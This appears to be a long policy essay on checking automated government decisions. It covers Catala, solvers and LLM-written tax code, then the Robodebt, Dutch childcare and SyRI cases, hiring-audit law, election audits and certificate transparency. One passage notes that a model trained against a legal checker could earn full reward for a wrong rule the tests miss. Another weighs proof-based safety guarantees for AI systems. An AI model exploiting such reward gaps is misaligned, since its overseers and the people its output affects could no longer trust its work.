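⟨e₁, …, eₙ | j :- c⟩

where e₁ to eₙ are the exceptions, j is the condition for the general rule and c is its result. If exactly one exception applies, the program uses its value. If none applies and j is true, it uses c. If none applies and j is false, the law has a gap and the program reports that it has no answer. If two exceptions apply at once, the program stops and reports a conflict, even if both would give the same amount.

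Goutagny and colleagues use a simple income tax to illustrate a conflict between legal rules. The normal rate is 20%, but households earning no more than $10,000 pay 10%, and households with three or more children pay 15%. A poor family with three children qualifies for both exceptions. In an ordinary programming language, the programmer would have to check one condition before the other. That order would decide which rate the family pays, a question the legislature had left open, and the decision might go unnoticed.

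Writing the code also brings up smaller questions. Section 121 of the US tax code exempts profit on the sale of a home if the seller owned it and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. Catala deliberately has no unit called a year, so the programmer has to write 730 days and find a legal reason for that number, which in this case comes from a regulation. She must also establish whether the two years of ownership and the two years of residence have to overlap. (They don't.)

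### Family benefits in France

Merigoux and colleagues tested Catala on French family benefits, which depend on 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. Their Catala version took about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law. They compared its results with those of the government's online simulator and found no differences. However, the simulator didn't cover children in the care of social services, so they read its source code, which is part of the open-source project OpenFisca.

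The researchers found that OpenFisca had left out an exception in the law on family benefits. The law limits these benefits for households with high incomes, but the limit doesn't apply to families with one child in France's overseas territories. The researchers reported the error, and it was corrected.

Later writers have claimed more than the study supports. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) attributes the error to the benefit agency's own production software, but Merigoux and colleagues found it in the OpenFisca simulator and don't show that any family received the wrong payment. Still, a family that uses a faulty simulator may wrongly conclude that it has nothing to claim. Comparing results had missed the error, and the researchers found it only when they read the code closely.

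Whether lawyers can do that reading is less certain. Merigoux and colleagues reversed one comparison sign in Catala code for part of Section 121, then showed the code to 18 French law students with no programming experience. After a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says. Only two of the seven spotted the error, so five were willing to vouch for code that was wrong. The researchers call the result very encouraging after a two-hour introduction, which is fair, particularly as the students were reading foreign law.

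The researchers also used a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to show that a central step in translating Catala into an ordinary programming language preserves the code's meaning. The proof leaves out some features of the language, and because it starts from the Catala code, it can't show that the code matches the statute.

By late 2026, France had made limited use of Catala. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that the public finance administration has used it to code parts of its tax law, but not that Catala calculates the nation's tax bills. A separate tool called Mlang is closer to that role. Merigoux and two colleagues built it to replace the infrastructure around the administration's old income-tax code, and *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* reported in 2021 that the administration was officially moving its production system to Mlang.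 According to *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026), Mlang passed all 476 usable cases in the administration's private tests for 2018. But Mlang reproduces the old code's calculations, including any misreading of the law in them.

### A proof for every input, a test for every path

One way software can check a law written as code is to prove that a property holds for all possible inputs. Suppose a tax is 20% of income, minus a $500 credit, and the legislature never meant the tax authority to owe anyone money under this rule. A program called a solver looks for any income that makes the tax negative. It might return $1,000, since 20% of that is $200, and subtracting the credit leaves −$300. The programmer then sets a minimum tax of zero and runs the solver again. This time it proves that no income makes the tax negative, even incomes that nobody thought to test.

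The proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. A program that charged everyone nothing would also satisfy the requirement that tax is never negative.

The other way is to generate test cases systematically, as Goutagny and colleagues' tool CUTECat does for Catala programs. It runs the program on one set of facts and records every condition that determined the result. Then it reverses one of these conditions, uses a solver to find facts that fit the new combination, and runs the program again.

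With the simple income tax, CUTECat might start with a childless household that earns $50,000 and pays 20%. Reversing the condition about children gives a household with three children, which pays 15%. Reversing the condition about income instead gives a childless household that earns $10,000 and pays 10%. Reversing both gives the poor family with three children, and the program reports the conflict. These four tests cover every path through a rule that applies to millions of different households. The method suits Catala because its programs have no loops, so the number of paths is finite.

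Goutagny and colleagues ran the testing tool CUTECat on the code for the French housing benefit for tenants, part of a program of 19,655 lines, counting the text of the law. It generated 186,390 tests in 6 hours and 37 minutes. The tool uses round sums of money where possible, so that a lawyer can redo the calculation by hand.

It also found a real conflict in French law, which has one rule for people who share a flat and another for people who rent a single bedroom. Both rules apply to someone who shares a bedroom with roommates. Merigoux had already noticed this while writing the code and had asked the administrations concerned. They thought the case unlikely and never said which rule should apply.

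In a separate trial, the researchers planted 20 faults in the housing program, and CUTECat found all of them, in about half a second each on average. The researchers had created the faults by removing exceptions, duplicating them or reversing conditions, and had confirmed that each change caused a problem of the kind the tool detects, such as a gap or a conflict. If a programmer types 51% instead of 15%, that causes neither a gap nor a conflict. CUTECat will produce a test in which a large family pays 51%, and someone who knows the law has to notice the error. At one minute per test, a lawyer would need more than 3,100 hours to check all 186,390 tests, or about a year and a half of full-time work.

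### Letting a language model do the translating

The need for expert labour is the main obstacle to writing more law as code. Merigoux and colleagues needed four two-hour sessions with specialist lawyers to encode about 15% of Section 121. If language models could do the encoding, people outside government could afford it too. A welfare charity could build its own calculator from the published law and check how much the agency owes each of the charity's clients.

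Heydari and Leowald propose training a language model to translate legal provisions into an extended version of Catala that can also express obligations, permissions and prohibitions. A small, separate checker would look for category mistakes, gaps and conflicts, and use a solver to test properties such as the one about negative tax. During training, the model would write a batch of candidate programs for each provision. A program would get full marks if it was well formed and passed a set of tests, partial marks if it was well formed but failed some checks, and none otherwise. Training would then make the model more likely to write programs like those that scored above the batch's average.

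The design borrows from mathematics, where similar training has worked very well. Heydari and Leowald acknowledge that they haven't benchmarked their system. They call the checker a perfect reward signal because persuasive writing has no effect on a solver. But a model could still earn the full reward for a wrong rule if the tests didn't expose the error. In their example of German procedural deadlines, the checker proves that a deadline never falls before the event that triggers it. A program that gave people two months instead of one would also satisfy that condition. Catching the mistake would take a worked example from a legal textbook, so people would still have to supply enough good examples.

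*Law and Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns American tax forms into code. It treats every box on a form as a small function that depends on other boxes. A language model writes the functions from the official instructions, and the system runs them on sample returns for which the correct values of every box are already known. When a box comes out wrong, the model rewrites only that box's function. The researchers then tested the finished program on 51 returns that professional accountants had prepared and that the system had never used for repairs.

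The table shows the share of tax year 2025 returns that each approach got entirely right. In the first approach, the model works out the tax directly, using web searches. In the others, it writes a program, then either leaves it unchanged, debugs it in the usual way, or repairs it box by box.

| Model | No program | Program, one attempt | Usual debugging | Box-by-box repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
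| GPT-6 | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | not reported | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |
| Kimi K3 | not reported | 62.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Qwen 3.6 8B | not reported | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the rise from 66% to 100% that Han and colleagues emphasise came from having GPT-6 write a program, and the rest came from ordinary debugging. Box-by-box repair helped GPT-5.5 greatly on the 2025 forms. On the 2024 forms, however, GPT-5.5 scored only 35.3% with box-by-box repair, against 72.5% with ordinary debugging, mainly because it got the refund line wrong, which made every return with a refund incorrect. Most of the 2025 percentages also don't match any whole number of returns out of 51, so the researchers may not have scored every approach on the same returns. The evidence that the best models can now translate tax forms into code is therefore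 stronger than the evidence for box-by-box repair.

The 51 returns tested about 73% of the branches in the code (the alternative routes a calculation can take), so even a perfect score did not rule out mistakes in the rest.

Tax forms are also easier to translate into code than statutes, because the tax authority writes them for ordinary people and has already settled most questions of interpretation. Han and colleagues acknowledge that forms carry less legal authority than the statutes behind them. A charity that translated the forms could catch the tax authority breaking its own instructions. To show that the instructions broke the law, the charity would have to translate the statute, and the evidence that automatic translation works for statutes is much weaker.

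### Valid code that misstates the law

Heydari and Leowald consider automatic translation feasible partly because, in an earlier study of French tax law, a language model produced syntactically valid Catala code 88.8% of the time. Syntactic validity means only that the code follows the programming language's grammar. If a model wrote "> 3" instead of ">= 3" in the rule for large families, the code would still be valid and have no gaps or conflicts. A solver could still prove that the payment is never negative, but every family with exactly three children would lose $100 a month.

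Finding such an error requires comparing the code with something else. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* notes that researchers have mostly checked earlier translations against the administration's own code, a calculator or another translation. If the administration has misread the law, a translation that makes the same mistake will pass a check against its code. The paper instead recommends checking translations against independent records of real outcomes under successive versions of the law. Those records would help most where someone other than the agency made the decisions.

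Even reference answers prepared by professionals can be wrong. Han and colleagues picked 50 boxes at random and had an AI coding tool compare Claude Opus 5.5's version of each with the reference version. The tool proved that 43 pairs would always give the same result. In six of the other seven, the model had made a mistake. In the last, the mistake was in the reference, which used $400,000 for widowed taxpayers instead of the $200,000 specified in the official instructions.

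*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compares several translations of the same law and generates cases in which they lead to different decisions, so it doesn't need a reference. For the family benefit, software would produce a family with exactly three children and show that one version pays $400 and the other $300. A lawyer who can't read code could quickly tell which amount is correct. The method fails if every version contains the same mistake, which is more likely if one language model wrote them all.

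### What a statute leaves open

Many legal terms have no exact boundary. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart gave the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles or a tank on a war memorial. Similarly, a benefits law might reduce payments to claimants who live with someone "as a couple". A caseworker has to decide whether a claimant does and enter yes or no into the program. Software can then check that the payment was calculated correctly, but it can't check whether the caseworker judged the relationship correctly.

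Heydari and Leowald accept this and offer a weaker guarantee for such questions. The checker can confirm that an argument covers every required point in the right order. In their example from American constitutional law, it would confirm that the argument discusses whether an activity is "economic in nature", but not that the answer is right.

They also expect vagueness to shrink as courts decide more cases. If a court bans mopeds from the park because they are fast and dangerous, later courts must ban motorised scooters for the same reason. This is partly true, but one of their footnotes shows the risk. An American appeals court relied on an earlier ruling about a similar platform to decide that a dredge was not a vessel, and the Supreme Court then held that it was. Software that encoded the earlier ruling would have given a formally valid proof of the wrong answer.

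Statutes also give officials discretion on purpose. A legislature that can't foresee every hardship may let officials waive a rule when applying it would be cruel. A program can record that an official granted a waiver and check that she had the authority, but it can't check whether she was right to refuse another. Catala's manual warns that automating the law isn't neutral for the rule of law, and urges caution in automating laws other than those on tax and social benefits.

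Governments can avoid some of these difficulties by changing the law to suit the computer, much as the states that Scott studied changed society to fit their forms. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that Denmark has required new legislation to be "digital-ready" since 2018. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) considers writing computational laws in a formal language from the start. This would remove the ambiguity that troubles programmers, but the paper warns that it would introduce many other problems. Most voters surely couldn't read the laws they live under, and legislators might drop a hardship clause from a bill because it was difficult to program.

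When two statutes conflict, writing them in Catala can reveal the conflict but can't resolve it. Lawyers have traditional tie-breakers, such as preferring the later law or the more specific one, but these can point in opposite directions if the later law is the more general. Somebody with legal authority then has to choose which rule applies to, for example, a person who shares a rented bedroom.

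### Models without a specification

A model trained to predict fraud is even harder to verify, because there is no complete legal specification to check it against. No statute defines which combination of rent, family size and address makes a claim suspicious. If officials could write that down exactly, the agency could use the written rule instead of a model.

Engineers can sometimes do partial checks, such as proving that reporting a change of income on time never raises a claimant's risk score. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved comparable properties of small neural networks, with 300 neurons each, that advise pilots on how to avoid collisions. Engineers could express safe advice in terms of distance, speed and angle. Large language models are vastly bigger and take ordinary text as input, so it is hard both to prove a property and to say precisely what it should be. "Treats every claimant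 fairly" is a sensible requirement for a benefits decision, but it isn't a mathematical statement.

In 2024 Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed a much more ambitious use of proofs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their approach needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a limit on the probability that it won't. This guarantee depends on the world model being accurate. Other people can check the proof without trusting the AI system.

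Software that only issues payments could use quite a small world model, covering little more than accounts and legal rules. But if an AI caseworker must never cause serious hardship, the model has to predict what happens to a family after its payment stops. It would need to include the landlord, the grandmother who might lend them money and the child's asthma.

Critics focused on this part of the proposal. Andrew Dickson argued on the forum LessWrong in 2024 that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody can model complicated physical systems accurately enough to get strong guarantees about the AI threats people worry about most. Supporters can reply that a world model may include uncertainty and use worst-case assumptions where knowledge is lacking. That is reasonable for a machine with a narrow task, but worst-case assumptions about every family might prevent an AI caseworker from stopping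 any payment.

Later progress has mostly helped with the verifier. Heydari and Leowald describe how AI systems that write machine-checked proofs went from silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad to gold-medal standard a year later. Han and colleagues' 43 proofs about tax forms suggest that routine legal software can benefit too. These results weaken the old objection that proofs take too much expert labour. But finding proofs faster doesn't make a world model more accurate or help anyone agree on what counts as hardship.

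### Faithful to a bad rule

Suppose a legislature excludes an ethnic minority from a benefit. Programmers could write the exclusion in Catala beneath the article that creates it. CUTECat would find no conflict, and a solver could prove that no member of the minority will ever receive a payment. Proofs about the sealed rule would then confirm that the agency had applied it to everyone. A clerk who objected to the exclusion might once have deliberately lost a few files or ticked the wrong box, but the verified program would not, so better verification would help the government entrench an injustice.

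The rule may also be unlawful. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts against welfare recipients on a basis the law didn't allow, and a proof that the program met its specification would not have helped them.

More often, the law allows several readings and someone has to pick one. When researchers encoded French housing benefits, legal analysis and interviews revealed small decisions about interpretation, which *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* calls "micro-choices". Suppose the benefits law reduces payments to anyone who lives "with another adult", and 2,000 of the 50,000 claimants have a lodger. Whoever decides that a lodger counts as another adult will cut 2,000 payments on the same day. A court would decide the question in one claimant's case, after hearing both sides, and would give reasons.

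Programmers already make choices about how to interpret the law, usually in code that no outsider sees. If the agency publishes its code, Catala makes these choices easier to challenge, because a claimant's lawyer can find the line about lodgers directly beneath the article it interprets. But the program has to treat lodgers one way or the other from its first day, so someone will have made the choice long before a court can consider it.

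## Does evidence of wrongdoing lead to correction?

In November 2014, lawyers advised Australia's Department of Social Services that a proposed method of calculating welfare debts "did not accord with legislation", according to the legal magazine LSJ. The government used the method anyway, in a scheme known as Robodebt, from July 2015 to November 2019, and was still arranging compensation in 2026. Two rounds of litigation, a Royal Commission (a public inquiry that can compel evidence) and an anti-corruption investigation have since examined the files, so it is unusually clear who knew about the error and who could have stopped it.

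### How averaging created false debts

Income support in Australia depends on a person's earnings each fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which made the payments, had the fortnightly earnings that recipients had reported, but the tax office had only their annual income. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how a program compared the two by spreading the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and looking for fortnights in which this average was higher than the reported earnings. When it found one, the department asked the recipient to prove that she hadn't hidden income, and demanded money back if she couldn't.

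For example, a person could earn A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. The program would spread her yearly income of A$26,000 evenly and assume that she earned A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. She would therefore seem to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight without work.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit was A$500 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned. She correctly received A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights without work and nothing in the others. With earnings of A$1,000 a fortnight, she would have been entitled to nothing all year, so the program would calculate a debt of 13 × A$500, or A$6,500.

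She had in fact reported all her income. Her fortnightly reports added up to A$26,000, the same as the tax office's figure, so comparing the annual totals would have cleared her. Averaging works for people who earn the same amount all year, but many people on benefits have casual or seasonal jobs. The scheme also went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so a recipient might have had to find payslips from an employer that no longer existed.

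In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The New Daily (2023) reported that several people killed themselves while the government was pursuing them for false debts.

### Five years of warnings

The proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 did not mention averaging or the legal problem. Eleven years later, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior official at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while the two departments were preparing the proposal.

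Recipients who appealed could win. From 2016 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, repeatedly questioned the legal basis for averaging. On 8 March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the debts were unlawful. These dates come from the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, in which a minister blames the previous government, but the Royal Commission made a similar criticism. It found that Human Services felt free to reject the tribunal's reasoning and carry on, The Canberra Times reports. The department never appealed Carney's decisions. Only an appeal would have made them public, so later recipients couldn't rely on them.

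The manager of the department's appeals branch told the Royal Commission that she hadn't read one of the key rulings or the 2014 legal advice. She said that a branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, which works out to about 33 per person.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman began an investigation in early 2017, after public criticism of the scheme. Officials gave the Ombudsman the unfavourable legal advice from 2014 and a newer, favourable one, and said the old advice concerned a different proposal. The Royal Commission found that this was false and that officials had deliberately withheld the instructions to the lawyers, which would have revealed this. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally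 misled the investigation.

In July 2017 the barrister Peter Hanks told a conference that averaging was unlawful, and a government lawyer in the audience sent a summary to the head of Human Services. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* describes this episode and another in March 2019, when government lawyers wrote that a recipient's lawsuit "does not appear to be hopeless". The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called that a roundabout way of saying the case had prospects of success.

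By then many people knew, but only ministers and the heads of the two departments could stop the scheme without a court order, and they had promised the treasury large savings. The department could also avoid a ruling by cancelling the debt of anyone who sued, as it did with Madeleine Masterton, the recipient whose case wasn't hopeless. Her lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid then took up the case of Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the department had seized. The department returned it, but Amato's lawyers continued the case over less than A$100 in interest. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, said that aspects of averaging were unlawful. Two months later, five years after the first legal warning, the government conceded Amato's case and stopped raising debts from averages alone.

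### Who paid, and when

The government promised to refund what it had collected, and in 2021 it settled a class action for another A$112 million. That was about A$284 for each of the 394,000 people eligible, before deducting legal costs. The judge who approved the settlement remarked that a blunder is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy, and he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful.

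The Royal Commission had more documents and could question witnesses. Its 2023 findings included "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of legal foundation, according to a summary released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The claimants' lawyers appealed the old settlement the next year. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a new one worth an additional A$475 million, which about 125,000 people will share, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). That is an average of A$3,800 each. Under the lawyers' timetable, published in Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments would run from October 2026 to March 2027, and individually assessed payments would start in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

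The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts the total redress at about A$2.4 billion. That includes A$1.76 billion in cancelled and refunded debts, but the government had never collected about A$1 billion of those debts, so victims received much less than A$2.4 billion.

Few officials have faced serious consequences. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. It eventually found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and it cleared the other four. According to Open Forum's *Learning the lessons from "robodebt"*, the four included Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to cabinet as minister and later became prime minister. The anti-corruption commission didn't refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because a criminal court couldn't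 use their key admissions.

### What a proof would have shown

If Human Services had sealed its averaging rule before the scheme began and published a zero-knowledge proof for each debt, every proof would have been valid, because the program did what its designers intended.

Writing the law as code would have helped more. A programmer working in Catala would have had to put the division by 26 directly beneath the text of a law that requires a different calculation. A solver could also have searched for someone who reported her income correctly but was still charged a debt, and it would have found the seasonal worker within seconds. But the government would have learned nothing that its lawyers hadn't already told it. By the end of 2016, when critics were describing the flaw in public, the scheme had run for about 18 months, and it continued for almost three more years. Better technical evidence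 might have exposed the flaw sooner, but there is little reason to think it would have made the government act faster once the flaw was public.

Evidence might have helped most before March 2015, when the cabinet committee could still have easily rejected the Robodebt proposal. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue that explaining a program is rarely enough, because many problems start in its purpose or in the assumptions behind it. They want organisations to keep records of the whole process, from commissioning a system to investigating its effects. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) included a simple version of this idea in its 57 recommendations, saying that any legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation should go to cabinet with the proposal. It also recommended that the government consider publishing the rules behind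 automated decisions and creating a body to audit those decisions.

Records protect people only if the reviewer can see all of them. The Ombudsman had the damning advice but not the instructions that explained it. A sealed log of the correspondence would have shown that something was missing, but only if officials had entered the instructions in it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can claim a childcare benefit, which the tax authority pays in advance. For years, the authority demanded back a whole year's benefit from parents who had made small mistakes. A mother who received €10,000 and couldn't prove that she had paid the last €500 of her own share of the childcare costs might have to repay all €10,000. The authority also labelled many parents as fraudsters, often on very little evidence, and then refused them ordinary repayment plans.

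From 2013 a program gave each application a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority concluded that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials had no information about why an application had received a high score.

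As in Australia, an insider had warned the government early. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors set the memo aside. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of about 230 families the same year and also called for compensation. He couldn't enforce this, and it took two persistent members of parliament and reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws to make the matter public. A parliamentary committee published its findings, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020. The government resigned the next month, but Mark Rutte remained prime minister after the election in March. Victims received at least €30,000 each, though processing tens of thousands of claims has taken years.

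The courts failed in a way that Australia's courts did not. Until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted that the law required full repayment. Code that implemented the law perfectly would therefore have included the harshest part of the scheme, and a lawyer checking it against the case law would have approved it.

Testing the risk program would have been more useful. An auditor could have scored every application twice, changing only the nationality, and the authority could not have validly proved that the scores stayed the same. The test would have exposed the discrimination years earlier, but parents of every nationality would still have had to repay the full amount over minor errors.

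### The SyRI judgment

SyRI, a Dutch fraud-detection program separate from the one used for childcare benefits, combined government records on work, taxes, benefits, housing and debts to flag addresses where fraud seemed likely. Local authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods. The government didn't tell people when SyRI had flagged them, so they had little chance to challenge the flag themselves.

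Civil liberties organisations, joined by a trade union and two well-known writers, sued the state over SyRI in 2018. The government refused to disclose the risk model because people might learn to evade it. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because neither the court nor the public could verify how the program worked. The government didn't appeal, and SyRI ended less than two years after the lawsuit began.

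The claimants in The Hague won without proving that the program had made a mistake, because the court counted the state's secrecy against it. In Australia, recipients had to show that their debts were wrong. If more courts took the Hague court's view, agencies would have a strong reason to make their systems checkable. Sealed rules and zero-knowledge proofs could meet part of the court's objection, but a judge would still need to see the risk factors to decide whether they justified such an intrusion.

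The SyRI case also supports the argument in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) that public challenge depends on three conditions: people can organise, power is divided so that someone else can judge the decision-maker, and challengers have independent information. The paper is mainly about AI companies, but the conditions apply to governments too. In the SyRI case, the challengers' ability to organise and the court's power to judge the government made up for much of the independent information they lacked. The victory was limited, however, because the court objected to this particular law, and parliament later passed a broader law on sharing data between agencies, which opponents nicknamed "Super SyRI".

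### New York's audits of hiring software

In 2021 New York City passed Local Law 144, one of the first laws to require audits of automated decisions. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers that use certain software to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the software.

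The auditor mostly calculates impact ratios. If the software advances 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But the New York law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

To test compliance for *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, the city's rules interpret this narrowly, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. An employer with an embarrassing audit can let a recruiter make the final choice, conclude that the law doesn't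 apply and publish nothing.

The city relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported in December 2025 that the responsible department had received two complaints in two years. Operators at the city's helpline misdirected 75% of the test calls made by the comptroller's staff. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

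The low number of complaints is unsurprising, because a rejected applicant can't tell whether software rejected her or calculate an impact ratio from one rejection. The employer and the vendor have the evidence, but fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation give them little reason to share it. The law comes close to what Sania, Ziosi and Barez call a symbolic safeguard, although the comptroller's audit shows that a second body can at least expose such a safeguard.

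### Election audits that force a full count

Two checks from other fields have worked much better. One is the risk-limiting audit, which compares machine vote counts with the paper ballots. Officials draw ballots at random and check whether the machine recorded each one correctly. They stop when the sample gives strong evidence that the reported winner actually won. If it never does, they count every ballot by hand, and the hand count becomes the result.

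Suppose the winner leads by 5% of all ballots. Each vote a machine switches from the loser to the winner changes the gap by two votes, so a false lead of this size would require errors on at least 2.5% of ballots. The chance that n randomly drawn ballots would all match the machine's records is then at most 0.975ⁿ, which falls below 5% once officials have drawn 119.

Lindeman and Stark explain the standard method in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (2012). It needs slightly more ballots, because it leaves room for a few harmless errors:

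n ≈ −2γ ln(α) / m

Here m is the lead as a share of all ballots, and α is the risk limit, the largest acceptable chance that a wrong result survives the audit. The allowance for errors, γ, is usually about 1.039. With a lead of 5% and a risk limit of 5%,

n ≈ 2 × 1.039 × 2.996 / 0.05 ≈ 125.

So 125 ballots are enough if all of them match, whether 20,000 people voted or 20 million. A lead of 0.5% would require about 1,250. If one ballot shows that the machine overstated the winner's lead by one vote, officials need to draw just under 30 more. If it shows that the machine switched a vote from the loser to the winner, they need to draw about 135 more.

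Colorado has used these audits statewide since 2017. Counties hand in their machines' records before officials roll ten-sided dice in public to choose the ballots, so nobody can know in advance which records will be checked. Georgia's audit of the 2020 presidential election became a full hand count because Joe Biden led by only about 0.3%. In about a week, officials found several thousand ballots that four counties had failed to count. The lead shrank by more than 1,000 votes, but Biden still won.

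For these audits, the law sets in advance how much evidence is enough and what happens if it is missing, so the public doesn't have to persuade a minister that something is wrong. But the audits can't show that officials kept the paper ballots safe or that every voter was eligible. They also don't convince everyone, and millions of Americans continued to believe that Biden had lost Georgia.

A benefits agency could borrow the method. Each month an outside auditor could draw 119 stopped payments at random and check each claimant's real circumstances. If the agency had stopped at least 2.5% of the payments by mistake, the auditor would have less than a 5% chance of finding no errors. A law could require the agency to restore all the stopped payments until it had reviewed them if the auditor found any errors. Under Robodebt, a check of that size against payslips would almost certainly have found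 errors in the first month. The auditor would need the right to see the payslips, and parliament would have to accept the cost of restoring some payments that the agency had been right to stop.

### How Symantec lost the browsers' trust

The other success concerns the certificates a web browser uses to check that it has reached, for example, a bank's real website and not a copy. Companies called certificate authorities issue them. For a long time a browser would accept a certificate for any website from any authority it trusted, so one careless or dishonest authority could put users of any website at risk. In 2011 someone broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and created false certificates for Google, which attackers used to spy on people in Iran.

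Google responded with Certificate Transparency, a system in which certificate authorities record the certificates they issue in public, append-only logs. Website owners can search these logs for certificates they never requested.

In September 2015, Google staff found certificates for google.com in the logs that Google hadn't asked for. They came from a subsidiary of Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities. Symantec said employees had created them as a test. It fired those employees and reported 23 such certificates. Google quickly found more in the logs, and Symantec then admitted to another 164 for existing websites, plus 2,458 for web addresses that nobody had registered. In January 2017, Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, found more in the logs. Google concluded that Symantec had failed to supervise partners that had issued at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec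 disputed this, saying only 127 were faulty.

Google could act without Symantec's agreement because it made the Chrome browser. It announced that Chrome would gradually stop accepting Symantec's certificates, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, adopted a similar plan. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor in 2017, and by October 2018 Chrome rejected all certificates from Symantec's old system.

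Google found the first false certificates within days, but the full penalty took three years. Symantec had issued about 30% of the web's certificates, and rejecting them all at once would have blocked people from many legitimate websites. The benefits agency that can't cancel its vendor's contract has the same problem. But website owners could buy certificates from other companies, while the agency had let its only alternative disappear.

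Stopping Robodebt would have embarrassed the ministers and department heads responsible for it and cost them money. By contrast, Google was one of Symantec's victims and had little to lose by punishing it. It also helped that the question was simple, namely whether the owner of google.com had requested the certificate. But voters had no say in how Google used this power, and a smaller website owner who found a false certificate would have had to hope that a browser maker cared enough to act.

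### Do explanations leave people dependent on experts?

In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Pamuk argues that the usual ways of explaining automated decisions can increase other people's power over citizens. One popular method, the counterfactual explanation, tells a person what would have changed the result. For example, an applicant for a residence permit might learn that she would have succeeded with more money in the bank.

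That helps the applicant, but it also lets the agency influence how she lives without telling her whether the rule is reasonable or why the agency mentioned her savings and not something else. Pamuk imagines a child protection program that tells parents to quit alcohol or move house if they want to keep their child. They could hardly refuse, even if the advice made no sense to them. The US State Department announced in 2025 that it would use AI to search foreign students' social media posts for support for terrorist groups, and to revoke visas. A list of phrases to avoid would help students keep their visas, but it would also teach them to censor themselves.

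Second, she criticizes transparency about the model itself. Most people can't interpret a model's parameters, and neither can many officials, so both rely on experts who choose what to simplify and leave out. These experts often work for the company that built the system. The child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, was exceptionally open about the program it uses to score reports of possible neglect, publishing its methods and commissioning outside evaluations. Researchers have argued ever since about whether the program is biased, but according to Pamuk, county officials have never publicly defended their choices to the families most affected.

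She wants officials to give a system-level justification instead. They would have to explain in ordinary language what the system is for, why it pursues that goal, which mistakes it treats as worse, and who gains and loses. The public would judge the answers by political standards and could demand resignations. Her best example is the formula the British government used to assign A-level grades in 2020 after cancelling exams because of the pandemic. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost most. Once the government explained its aim of limiting grade inflation, people could see how that aim led to the unequal results. Students protested, and the government dropped the formula within four days. Two senior officials lost their jobs, but the education secretary kept his for another year.

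This case may also have a simpler explanation. Hundreds of thousands of families received bad news on the same morning, many of them middle-class voters who could compare results with their neighbours. They might well have forced a reversal without any official justification.

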